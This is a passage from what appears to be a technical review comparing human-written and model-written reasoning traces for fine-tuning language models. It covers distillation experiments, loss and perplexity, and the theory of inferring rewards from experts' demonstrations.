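- Version 3 added a section that tried special cases or a much simpler version of the problem.
- Version 4 put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because the researchers had noticed that people tend to state conclusions before the steps that support them.

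The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version. For comparison, they used 50 traces on the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long traces with backtracking and self-checking. They also used several thousand traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which follows instructions well but does not normally reason this way. They tested the models on 256 recent competition problems. *Pass@1* is the average accuracy over 64 attempts per problem, and *maj@64* is the accuracy of the most common answer among the 64.

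| Training traces | Number | Pass@1 | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model with instructions only | 50 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model with examples as well | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, instructions only | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
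| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with examples as well | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| QwQ, correct answers | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ, wrong answers | 50 | 21.2% | 33.6% |

All of the human versions produced much worse results than the QwQ traces, and the rewriting didn't help. Pass@1 with the human versions was about the same as the 5.4% that Qwen2.5-32B reached without fine-tuning when its prompt contained 20 QwQ traces. Fine-tuning on just 20 correct QwQ traces gave the model a pass@1 of 17.1%, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model specialised in mathematics.

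Length and phrases such as "but wait" do not fully explain the advantage of the QwQ traces. Removing the ten most frequent such phrases left pass@1 at 18.7%. QwQ traces averaging about 2,400 tokens gave 19.7%, even though every human version was longer on average.

Having a language model edit the human solutions helped a little. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to add moments of doubt and verification. It was supposed to keep the original text, but its versions were shorter, apparently because it cut repetition. Pass@1 roughly doubled in the better case, and maj@64 in the other case slightly exceeded the larger model's 16.1%.

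The results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct complicate the contrast between humans and models. Although the researchers explicitly asked this model for exploratory, self-correcting reasoning, its traces, like the human ones, were no substitute for QwQ's. The first human version had 50 traces instead of thousands, yet it scored slightly higher on maj@64 than both sets of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct traces. The human-trained model was much less consistent, however, and rarely reached the right answer on a given attempt, but the right answer was its most common one more often than one would expect from pass@1 alone.

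Du and colleagues may also have underestimated the human traces, because they tuned their training settings on the QwQ traces and used those settings throughout. These settings had a large effect. With a learning rate ten times higher, the same 50 QwQ traces gave a pass@1 of only 6.5%, and with one ten times lower they gave 8.5%. The human traces might have done better with a learning rate chosen for them. QwQ also had 512 attempts at each problem, from which the researchers picked one correct trace of suitable length. The volunteers' traces went through no such selection, and they varied in style, which the researchers suspect made them harder to learn from.

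The experiment was very small, and its result depended on the size of the model being trained. Even the QwQ traces did not produce a comparable improvement in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The study also did not test recordings of people thinking aloud. Version 4 presents a plausible order of discovery, which may not be the order in which the volunteer found the solution.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compares training on raw traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with training on summaries of those traces and on explanations written from them afterwards. For three of the four models trained, the raw traces gave the highest accuracy on a set of questions about events in time. No human wrote any of these texts, so human authorship can't explain the difference. Some of the disadvantage of human solutions may also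 arise because they are explanations written after the fact, but the experiment used only one set of questions, and the fourth model did not follow the pattern.

### Where human solutions did as well

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the clearest exception in the study by Chandra and colleagues. Human solutions raised its MATH accuracy from 53% to 56%, while traces from Gemma-2-27B left it at 52% or 53%. The model's own correct traces raised it to 55%, and only correct traces from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the human solutions. These differences are small, since one point is five problems on a test of 500. The researchers think Qwen had little left to gain on such problems because it was much better at mathematics than the other two models before fine-tuning. If so, the large advantages of model-written traces seen with Gemma and Llama may not extend to models that already reason well.

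The results for programming are mixed. In *LeetCodeDataset*, Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on solutions to about 2,600 problems from the coding practice website LeetCode. The human solutions came from public code repositories, and a larger Qwen model wrote the others. The researchers had verified that both sets were correct.

| Test | Human solutions | Model-written solutions |
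|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 55.5% | 79.9% |
| MBPP | 53.4% | 77.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to February 2025 | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| LeetCode problems from July 2024 onwards | 10.9% | 12.5% |

Training on the model-written solutions gave far better results on the two easier tests, but the gap nearly disappeared on the two harder ones. On the 256 recent LeetCode problems, the gap was about four problems. Xia and colleagues note that the human solutions often had few comments and little reasoning, so the large gaps may come from comparing bare code with code that includes some explanation. The model-written set also drew partly on the human one, because the researchers showed the larger model parts of the human code when it kept failing a problem.

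All of these studies judge the trained models by final answers or by whether their code passes tests. A process reward is supposed to improve the steps, and judging the steps could change the result of the comparison. It did in the study by Uesato and colleagues, where the model fine-tuned on human solutions had fewer faulty steps behind its correct answers than the outcome-trained model. Chandra and colleagues did not systematically check the steps of their trained models, so a model trained on wrong-answer traces may get more answers right while also learning some of the bad reasoning.

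### A stronger model's traces or the model's own

Most of the model-written traces in these experiments came from a model stronger than the one being trained, so some of their advantage may come from the stronger model's ability. The experiments with self-generated traces show a smaller advantage over human solutions. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% on MATH when trained on its own correct traces, 17% on human solutions, and 23% on correct traces from Gemma-2-27B. Training on its own wrong-answer traces gave 15%, so for this model, wrong-answer traces were better training material than human solutions only when a stronger model wrote them. Llama, however, did about as well with its own correct traces (23%) as with Gemma's (22%).

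Other studies also disagree about whether a model learns more from its own solutions or from a stronger model's. Singh and colleagues found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger one's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026), however, reports that a model did markedly worse when trained on traces from the more capable DeepSeek-R1 than when trained on its own.

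As in reinforcement learning, a model that trains on its own correct traces learns nothing from problems it never solves. Gemma-2-2B had only 1,295 correct traces of its own for the 7,500 MATH problems. A developer would need a stronger model or a human to supply traces for most of the remaining problems, and at the limit of what current models can do, there may be no stronger model.

The model-written training sets in these studies also relied on some way of checking answers or code, even if only to separate wrong-answer traces from correct ones. Developers would often have no such check for model-written traces about diagnoses or legal arguments, so they couldn't easily tell what share was badly flawed. In the experiment with deliberately flawed traces, the model-written traces had almost no advantage over human solutions when a quarter of them were badly flawed, and they were worse than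 human solutions when half were.

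## Why would model-written reasoning be easier to learn from?

The most common explanation is that model-written traces are closer to what the policy would write. Experiments that compare one model-written source with another support part of this explanation. Training on unfamiliar text can make a model worse at reasoning, and putting similar ideas into more familiar words can prevent this. But models learned little from several sets of very familiar traces, or got worse, so familiarity alone doesn't make traces easy to learn from.

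### What loss and perplexity measure

Researchers usually measure how close a source of text is to the policy by the policy's average loss per token on that text, or by the text's perplexity. The average loss estimates a quantity called *cross-entropy*. If $p$ is the source's own probability distribution over the texts it might write, cross-entropy is the sum of two terms:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \;=\; H(p) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

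The *entropy* $H(p)$ is the loss that would remain if the policy matched the source's distribution exactly, so it measures how varied the source's writing is. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the extra loss caused by differences between the two distributions, and it is zero only if they are identical.

Suppose the next word in a solution could be "so", "hence" or "thus", and the policy gives these words probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The policy's average loss at that word would be as follows for three imaginary authors.

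| Author's habit | Entropy | KL divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the three words in the policy's own proportions | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Always writes "so" | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always writes "hence" | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The author who always writes "so" has a lower loss than the author whose habits match the policy's exactly. A high loss can therefore mean that a writer is distant from the policy or only that the writing is varied. For traces sampled from a language model, researchers can estimate the entropy from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. Nobody has such probabilities for a human author, so it is unclear how much of the higher starting loss that Chandra and colleagues measured on human solutions comes from distance.

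Perplexity also averages over all tokens equally, whatever their importance. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), answers from a prompt asking for as much repetition as possible had lower perplexity than GPT-4's ordinary answers. The paper concludes that perplexity reflects fluency and a match in style more than meaning.

Familiar text should still be safer to train on, because learning text that is already fairly probable should need smaller changes to the model's weights, which disturb less of what the model can already do. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that training on higher-perplexity text tended to accompany a greater loss of ability on other tasks.

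### Separating style from substance

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tested whether unfamiliar style makes reasoning traces harder to learn from. Their method, TESSY, has two models write each trace. A stronger model, the *teacher*, writes the parts that solve the problem, such as code and numbers. The model that will later train on the trace writes the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see".

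The models take turns. The current writer produces up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier finds where the text stops being the kind that model is supposed to write. The software discards everything after that point, and the other model continues. To train the classifiers, the researchers had the teacher mark the stylistic passages in 100,000 segments from each model. The model being trained also writes the final answer after the reasoning.

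The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B. The student, Qwen3-8B, already had extensive reasoning training and was trained further on traces for 80,000 programming questions, some of them repeated. The table gives the student's accuracy on three programming tests.

| Training traces | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS alone | 41.3% | 22.1% | 8.7% |
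| TESSY | 62.9% | 36.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen's own, best of five attempts | 54.6% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen's own, written with a reference answer from GPT-OSS | 51.5% | 19.3% | 14.2% |

The teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens in TESSY's traces, and Qwen wrote the rest. Training on these traces raised Qwen's OJBench score by nearly seven points, while training on traces written by the teacher alone lowered it by ten. TESSY's advantage was about 17 points with GPT-OSS as the teacher, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and only 1 with a larger model from Qwen's own family, as one would expect if a difference in style caused the loss.

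The match between the traces and the model being trained has to be quite specific. Qwen3-8B scored 1.9 points lower on OJBench when trained on traces that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had helped write than when trained on traces it had helped write itself. The larger model scored 2.8 points lower with the smaller model's traces than with its own.

However, TESSY may have changed the reasoning as well as the style. A phrase such as "Alternatively, here's an idea" commits the next sentence to a new approach, so the model that writes the connecting phrases has some control over the direction of the argument. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per problem, the jointly written traces scored 11 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS did alone. GPT-OSS scored slightly higher only when it had 64,000 tokens. Qwen's phrases had apparently led GPT-OSS to finish sooner.

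The harm also depended on what the model had learned before. Traces from GPT-OSS alone improved the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not had the later reasoning training. TESSY's advantage shrank to 0.4 points on OJBench but was still 7 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro. An unfamiliar style seems to do the most damage to a model that already has its own way of reasoning.

### Removing the most improbable tokens

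*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) uses token probabilities to decide which of the teacher's tokens to replace, without classifying them as style or substance. In its method, reverse speculative decoding, the teacher proposes each token. The software keeps the token if the model being trained gives it a probability of at least 1%, and otherwise draws one from that model.

The student was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, trained using 1,000 hard problems in mathematics, science and logic. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model. The table includes the share of tokens with a probability below 1% in each set of traces. Accuracy is an average over four tests.

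| Training traces | Tokens below 1% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.70% | 20.6% |
| 7B teacher alone | 2.98% | 20.3% |
| Reverse speculative decoding | 0.09% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B's own | 0.00% | 25.8% |

The filter rejected 0.64% of the teacher's proposals, about one token in 156. But each replacement changes the tokens that follow, so the finished traces differ from the teacher's in many more places. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, because the teacher on its own solved 234 problems and the filtered method solved 180 of those.

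Training on the model's own correct traces, which contained no improbable tokens, brought no improvement. This was also true when the researchers allowed 203 attempts per problem, to match the compute used by the filtered method, and obtained correct traces for 189 problems. In this experiment, removing improbable tokens prevented harm, but the model improved only when the traces also contained something from the teacher.

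That improvement was just 1.3 points, and it didn't carry over to other models. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 39.3% to 34.8% when trained on the traces made for Qwen3-0.6B, but rose to 41.8% when trained on traces made for Qwen3-1.7B itself. Traces made for Llama-3.2-1B left its accuracy almost unchanged. A human expert writing for a general reader could not match a particular model this closely.

### Missing steps, length and visible search

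Human solutions skip steps and hide false starts, which may make them hard to learn from. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged model-written traces to find out which features matter. They started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered set. Each trace had an exploratory part followed by a clean write-up, and the changes to steps affected only the exploratory part. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

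| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |
| All exploratory steps deleted | 49.5% |

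When the researchers deleted the exploration and kept only the write-up, the model did worse than with no training. The remaining text resembled a textbook solution, although a language model had written it. This suggests that polished explanations are poor training data for such a model, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Length and style alone don't explain the benefit of exploration. Models trained on traces with shuffled steps wrote even longer answers than those trained on unaltered traces and used many words associated with searching, but their accuracy didn't improve. Over 92% of their answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The shuffled traces contained the same sentences as the originals, so their style was the same.

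Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. This is too strong, because accuracy collapsed when they corrupted every digit. Shuffling also affects content, since it can separate a result from the calculation that produced it. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since two of the four tests have 40 problems or fewer, and removing a fifth of the sentences with searching words gave lower accuracy (62.3%) than removing all of them.

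The evidence on missing steps is also mixed. Kim, Seo and Lee compared filtered traces with the DeepSeek-R1 originals, and the steps looked about the same size in both, so their method helped without filling gaps. Missing steps may matter most when later steps depend on them.

Smaller models may not benefit from visible search. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on long and short solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The long solutions, which included reflection, came from QwQ-32B-Preview, and the short ones came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They separately compared a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 3-billion-parameter one as teachers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for five of the models.

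| Model being trained | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Long traces were worse than short ones for models of up to 3 billion parameters and better for larger models. The four Llama models followed the same pattern. Larger models may benefit from long traces partly because they know more about the subject, since the disadvantage of long traces was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialised in mathematics.

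### The ability of the teacher

Model-written traces may also work well simply because a more capable model wrote them. The table supports this for the larger models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 6.5 points higher with the large teacher than with the small one. But the smallest model did better with the small teacher, and the choice made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-3B, which served as its own small teacher. In Kim, Seo and Lee's experiment, traces from DeepSeek-R1 did as much harm as those from the 7B teacher, even though DeepSeek-R1 has about a hundred times as many parameters.

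A capable teacher can supply approaches that the model would seldom find by itself, but the model has to be able to use them. Human experts can do this too when they solve problems that the model can't. Their ability is a good reason to keep using their solutions, but it doesn't explain why models often learn less from them than from model-written ones.

### One author or many

A large set of human solutions usually comes from many people, while a model-written set often comes from a single model. Du and colleagues suspected that differences in style between their volunteers made the traces harder to learn from, and the entropy term shows how this could happen. If one expert always writes "so" and another always writes "hence", each has an entropy of zero at that word, but a dataset drawn equally from both has an entropy of 0.69. A model that can't tell the two experts apart can't get its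 average loss at that word any lower than this. The problem may be smaller in a long solution, where earlier lines can reveal who is writing.

The studies of model-written traces offer only indirect evidence, which goes against this explanation. Li, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture of one part long traces to four parts short ones. The model scored 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone, even though the two kinds came from different models and looked quite different. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on equal numbers of traces from GPT-OSS and Qwen. It scored 11.9% on OJBench, compared with 8.7% when trained on GPT-OSS traces alone.

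Mixing two authors is evidently not harmful in itself. But two language models may differ much less than fifty mathematicians and engineers do, so the explanation could still hold for human solutions. A fairer test would compare one expert's solutions to fifty problems with solutions to the same problems by fifty different experts.

### Lower loss but worse results

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that models did better when trained on the traces with higher loss, which suggests that low loss isn't what makes traces good to learn from. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only those with correct final answers. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and about 0.6 on the GPT-OSS traces. But all four models they trained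 did better with the GPT-OSS traces on average over five tests, by about five points for the three Qwen models and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Training for longer didn't close the gap.

The identity at the start of this section helps explain this. By the end of training, the model has moved towards the source, so much of the remaining loss may reflect how varied the source is rather than how far it was from the model at first. The researchers also found that the DeepSeek traces contained more routine tokens with near-zero loss, such as those in simple sums. If a tenth of a source's tokens have a loss of 1.5 and the rest have a loss of 0.05, the average is about 0.2. If the share of hard tokens rises to three tenths, the average is nearly 0.5, even though each hard token has the same loss as before.

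In both sources, the tokens with the highest loss were mostly words that redirect or advance the argument rather than details within a step. Typical examples were "Perhaps" and "Another" in the DeepSeek traces and "Thus" and "yields" in the GPT-OSS traces. Another language model classed 33% of DeepSeek's steps as proposing a new approach and 62% as carrying an approach forward, compared with 23% and 75% for GPT-OSS. Models trained on the DeepSeek traces also tended to jump from one proposal to the next without working any of them out.

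To test whether this habit was the cause, the researchers kept the half of the DeepSeek traces with the smallest share of steps containing branching words. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% with the full set to 59.6%, while the other half gave 56.2%. Discarding the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so length was not the problem. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace did much more harm with the GPT-OSS traces than with the DeepSeek ones, where accuracy sometimes rose, so the GPT-OSS steps apparently depended more on one another. Li, Cao and colleagues showed that a model can benefit from seeing a search, and these results show that some of the ideas in the search have to be followed through.

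These findings make it harder to interpret the experiments on style. Huang and colleagues class words such as "wait" and "but" as style, and Li, Yue and colleagues do the same for the words whose ranking shifted most in training, including "wait" and "Let". Li, Xi and colleagues treat similar words as the points where the reasoning's direction is set. Both descriptions can be right. The word "thus" may be a verbal habit in one line and mark the decisive inference in the next, yet the loss on it would be the same in both cases.

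### Why some distance is necessary

Other familiar traces have also trained models badly. The completely flawed solutions in the study by Chandra and colleagues had a low starting loss but left the model worse than before. Qwen3-8B became less accurate on all three tests after training on reasoning it had written with a reference answer in view (the last row of the TESSY table). Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such failures in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They found that a model given rich extra information about a problem writes shorter reasoning that expresses less uncertainty. Models trained on this reasoning did up to 40% worse on unfamiliar mathematics problems, because expressing doubt had helped them to change their approach.

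There is also a mathematical reason not to aim for perfect closeness. If the training traces are an unselected sample of the policy's own output, the KL divergence is zero, and on average training doesn't push the policy in any direction. Self-generated traces can teach the policy something only after selection, which moves their distribution away from the policy's. If a policy answers a question correctly with probability $q$ and the developer keeps only the correct traces, the KL divergence from the kept traces to the policy is exactly $-\log q$. If one attempt in four is correct, that is 1.39 for the whole trace, or less than 0.005 per token in a trace of 300 tokens. Everything the model could learn from the selection is in that small amount, which would be too small to notice beside the differences in average loss between authors.

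The useful differences between expert traces and the policy's own writing may lie in tokens to which the policy assigns very low probability. Suppose a model mentions kidney function in only one of every 200 traces about drug doses, so it gives the word "kidney" a probability of about 0.5% where a pharmacist would write it. Reverse speculative decoding with a 1% threshold would reject the word and almost always continue with something else. It would also reject the abbreviation "renal fn" if that were equally improbable. Losing the abbreviation would not matter, but without the word "kidney" the model might never learn to check kidney function.

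## What must be true of the expert for a reward to be inferred correctly?

Suppose a written solution leaves out a check. The expert may have skipped the check as a waste of time, or may have made it and seen no need to mention it. The text is the same either way, but checking deserves no reward in the first case and perhaps a large one in the second. A program that infers rewards (the *learner* below) therefore needs a *demonstrator model*, an assumption about how the expert's goals led to the behaviour.

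### The noisily rational expert

The usual assumption is that experts mostly choose good traces and make worse choices less often. As a formula, the probability that an expert writes trace $y$ in answer to question $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(x,y))}{\sum_{y' \in C} \exp(\beta R(x,y'))}$$

Here $C$ is the *choice set*, the traces the expert could have written, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the better ones. If $\beta$ is zero, every trace is equally likely. If $\beta$ is 1, one extra point of reward makes a trace about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers call an expert who chooses this way *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*.

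The formula can be inverted to infer rewards from probabilities. The difference in reward between two traces is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by $\beta$. In practice, nobody sees one expert answer the same question hundreds of times, so the learner has to estimate these probabilities by pooling evidence from many questions and experts.

A reward can be inferred correctly only if the expert cares about nothing except that reward, chooses from the options included in the inference, and makes only random mistakes. These conditions are doubtful for written reasoning, because writing takes effort, readers can fill in missing steps, and experts have skills that the model lacks.

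### The cost of writing

Suppose an expert can answer a question with one of three traces. Traces A and B are valid, but A spells out 12 steps and B 4. Trace C has 3 steps and is flawed. The expert gives valid traces a quality of 1 and flawed ones 0, but also finds writing tedious, which adds a penalty of 0.2 per step. The expert chooses by quality minus total penalty, with $\beta = 1$.

| Trace | Steps | Quality | Writing cost | Quality minus cost | Probability |
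|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (valid) | 12 | 1 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 0.12 |
| B (valid) | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| C (flawed) | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.27 |

A learner that doesn't know about the writing cost sees C more than twice as often as A. It infers that C is better than A by $\log(0.27/0.12)$, or about 0.8, when A is actually better by 1. It also infers that B is better than A by 1.6, although they are equally good.

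A more careful expert would not solve the problem. If $\beta$ were 5, the expert would write B 98% of the time, C less than 2%, and A even less often. A learner that knew $\beta$ would again score C 0.8 higher than A.

The quality of B also depends on who reads it. B is valid for a reader who can supply the missing steps, but a beginner might reasonably call it incomplete. When a language model writes a trace, it is also the next reader, because it has to continue from the text so far. The model may need a step on the page to get the next one right, even if a human reader finds that step tedious.

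### A reward that suits the expert but not the model

Now suppose a model produces a valid trace 80% of the time when it attempts something like A, but only 30% of the time when it attempts something like B. Its failed attempts at A are flawed traces of 12 steps, and its failed attempts at B look like C. The table shows each attempt's score under the inferred reward, which is quality minus 0.2 per step, ignoring a constant that makes no difference.

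| What the model attempts | Valid traces | Average inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −1.60 |
| B | 30% | −0.36 |
| C | 0% | −0.60 |

Training on this reward would push the model from A towards B, and its share of valid traces would fall from 80% to 30%. The result could be worse if the model never produced B. Its samples would then be a mixture of A and C, and because C scores above that group's average, training would make C, the flawed trace, more probable.

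The inferred reward reproduces the expert's choices exactly, so comparing its predictions with more of the expert's writing would not reveal the problem. B is the best choice for someone who can write it reliably and dislikes writing. But for this model, attempting A is better than attempting B as long as the penalty per step is less than about 0.06. A developer may want to penalize length, since tokens take time and money, but there is no reason for the penalty to match a human's dislike of writing.

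If the learner had recovered only quality, the model's weaker skills would not matter. Attempts at A would receive an average reward of 0.8 and attempts at B would receive 0.3, so training would favour A without anyone telling the model which style suited it. The learner should therefore recover the expert's standard of quality and leave out the expert's effort.

The numbers are invented. Some models would do better with B, just as the smaller models in the experiments by Li, Yue and colleagues learned more from short traces. But the best length for a model has little to do with the length an expert prefers to write.

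### Options the expert never considered

The formula also assumes that the expert considered every trace in the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will wrongly infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

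An expert may be unable to write trace A because years of practice have merged its 12 steps into 4. The expert can then choose only between B and C. A learner that assumes A was also available will take its absence as evidence that A is very bad, and will rate A lower with each additional expert trace.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a simulated person had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and each step carried a penalty. In one case, the person had only two routes available and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner wrongly assumed that shorter routes with less lava were also available, so it inferred that the person wanted to walk further and through more lava. In another case, the learner correctly inferred that lava was bad but mistook the penalty for each step for a benefit. A learner with the wrong idea of what an expert could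 have written could likewise mistake the effort of writing for a benefit, or make the opposite mistake.

Such reversals were rare. For every type of error the researchers tested, the median loss in true reward was zero. The average loss was large (2.06, when reaching the goal was worth 2) only when the best option was missing from the person's choices and the person also had options the learner didn't know about. A few extreme cases raised that average, and the researchers chose most of the options at random, so these results don't show how often the problem would arise with real experts.

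They also tried one error that real people might make. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that stopped short would have avoided the lava altogether. This gave a loss of 0.67. Published solutions have a similar bias, because they nearly always end in an answer. A reward inferred on the assumption that the experts considered and rejected "the evidence doesn't settle this" would penalise a model for that conclusion even when it was the best one available.

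### Estimating the cost from the same traces

The learner cannot estimate the writing cost along with the reward in the three-trace example, as the table below shows. Each row assumes a different cost per step and gives the qualities, measured relative to C, that would then explain the expert's choices.

| Assumed cost per step | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
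| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0 |

Every row gives the same probabilities of 0.12, 0.61 and 0.27, so no amount of such data could show which row is right. Whether A is the best trace or the worst depends on the row.

If somebody who knew the subject judged A and B equally good, only the row with a cost of 0.2 would fit, but the expert's traces don't contain that judgement. The learner could also single out that row by assuming that quality never depends on length, but a long trace may sometimes be better because it is more thorough.

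Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the much more general result that any behaviour is compatible with any reward. They split a person into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and simply produces that behaviour.

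One would normally dismiss such an explanation as contrived and prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help, at least when it means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to produce it, so none can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

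- The expert wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The expert wants exactly the actions observed, each for its own sake.
- The expert wants to avoid exactly those actions and always does the opposite of what they want.

A sensible explanation has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this greater length only informally, but they prove that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely changes the complexity. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish an expert who values sound reasoning from one who hates it and is bad at avoiding it. The result requires a reasonable programming language for measuring complexity, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

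Observing the person in more situations doesn't remove this ambiguity either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't supply. They point out that people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. A reader who sees "clearly, 31 remain" assumes that the writer skipped the subtraction because it was dull, not because subtraction is bad. That assumption is usually correct, but someone would have to build it into the learner.

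The theorem applies only to a learner that assumes nothing about the planner. A learner can instead assume, for example, that experts dislike writing and would rather be right than wrong. The reward it infers then depends on those assumptions, so inaccurate assumptions can lead it to the wrong reward.

### How wrong the demonstrator model can be

No model of the demonstrator will be exactly right, so it helps to know which errors still allow the reward to be inferred correctly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for three common models. In the first, the expert always acts optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, the formula above applies to each action separately, and an action's value depends on the best outcome it could lead to. In the third, *maximal causal entropy*, the expert wants both a high reward and varied behaviour.

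They used two standards for success. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to agree with the true reward only about which behaviour is best, while the stronger one requires it to correctly rank every possible way of behaving.

| Demonstrator model | Errors that leave the best behaviour unchanged | Errors that leave the full ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | The model can't recover the ranking even without errors |
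| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert's most likely actions are exactly the best ones | A wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

The standard for best behaviour is lenient, and an expert for whom writing takes effort might nearly meet it. In the three-trace example, the most likely trace was B, which is valid. But reinforcement learning usually compares traces that are far from the best, so it depends on the rest of the ranking. The error in that example was in the comparison between A and C. Of the errors that Skalse and Abate consider, only a wrong value of $\beta$ is sure to preserve the rest of a Boltzmann-rational learner's ranking.

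Even two of the standard models can conflict. Suppose one opening leads to a single trace worth 1.5, and another leads to an argument with ten possible wordings, each worth 1. An expert who picks whole traces by the formula, with $\beta = 1$, will choose the second opening 86% of the time, because ten of the eleven traces begin with it. Maximal causal entropy predicts the same percentage when each action has only one possible result, as it does in text. But a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality at each step would infer that the second opening is better by 1.8, although the best trace begins with the first. Such a learner would give too much credit to arguments that can be phrased in many ways.

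Skalse and Abate also found that none of the three models is robust to a mistake about what actions lead to, or about how much the expert discounts later rewards. Text makes the first mistake easier to avoid when the actions are tokens, because adding a token has the same known effect for everyone. That advantage disappears when the actions are ideas. "Try the short argument" leads an expert to a valid proof and may lead the language model to a flawed one. A reward transferred from the expert to the language model is then applied where actions have different results. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee success in that case, even if the model of the expert is exactly right.

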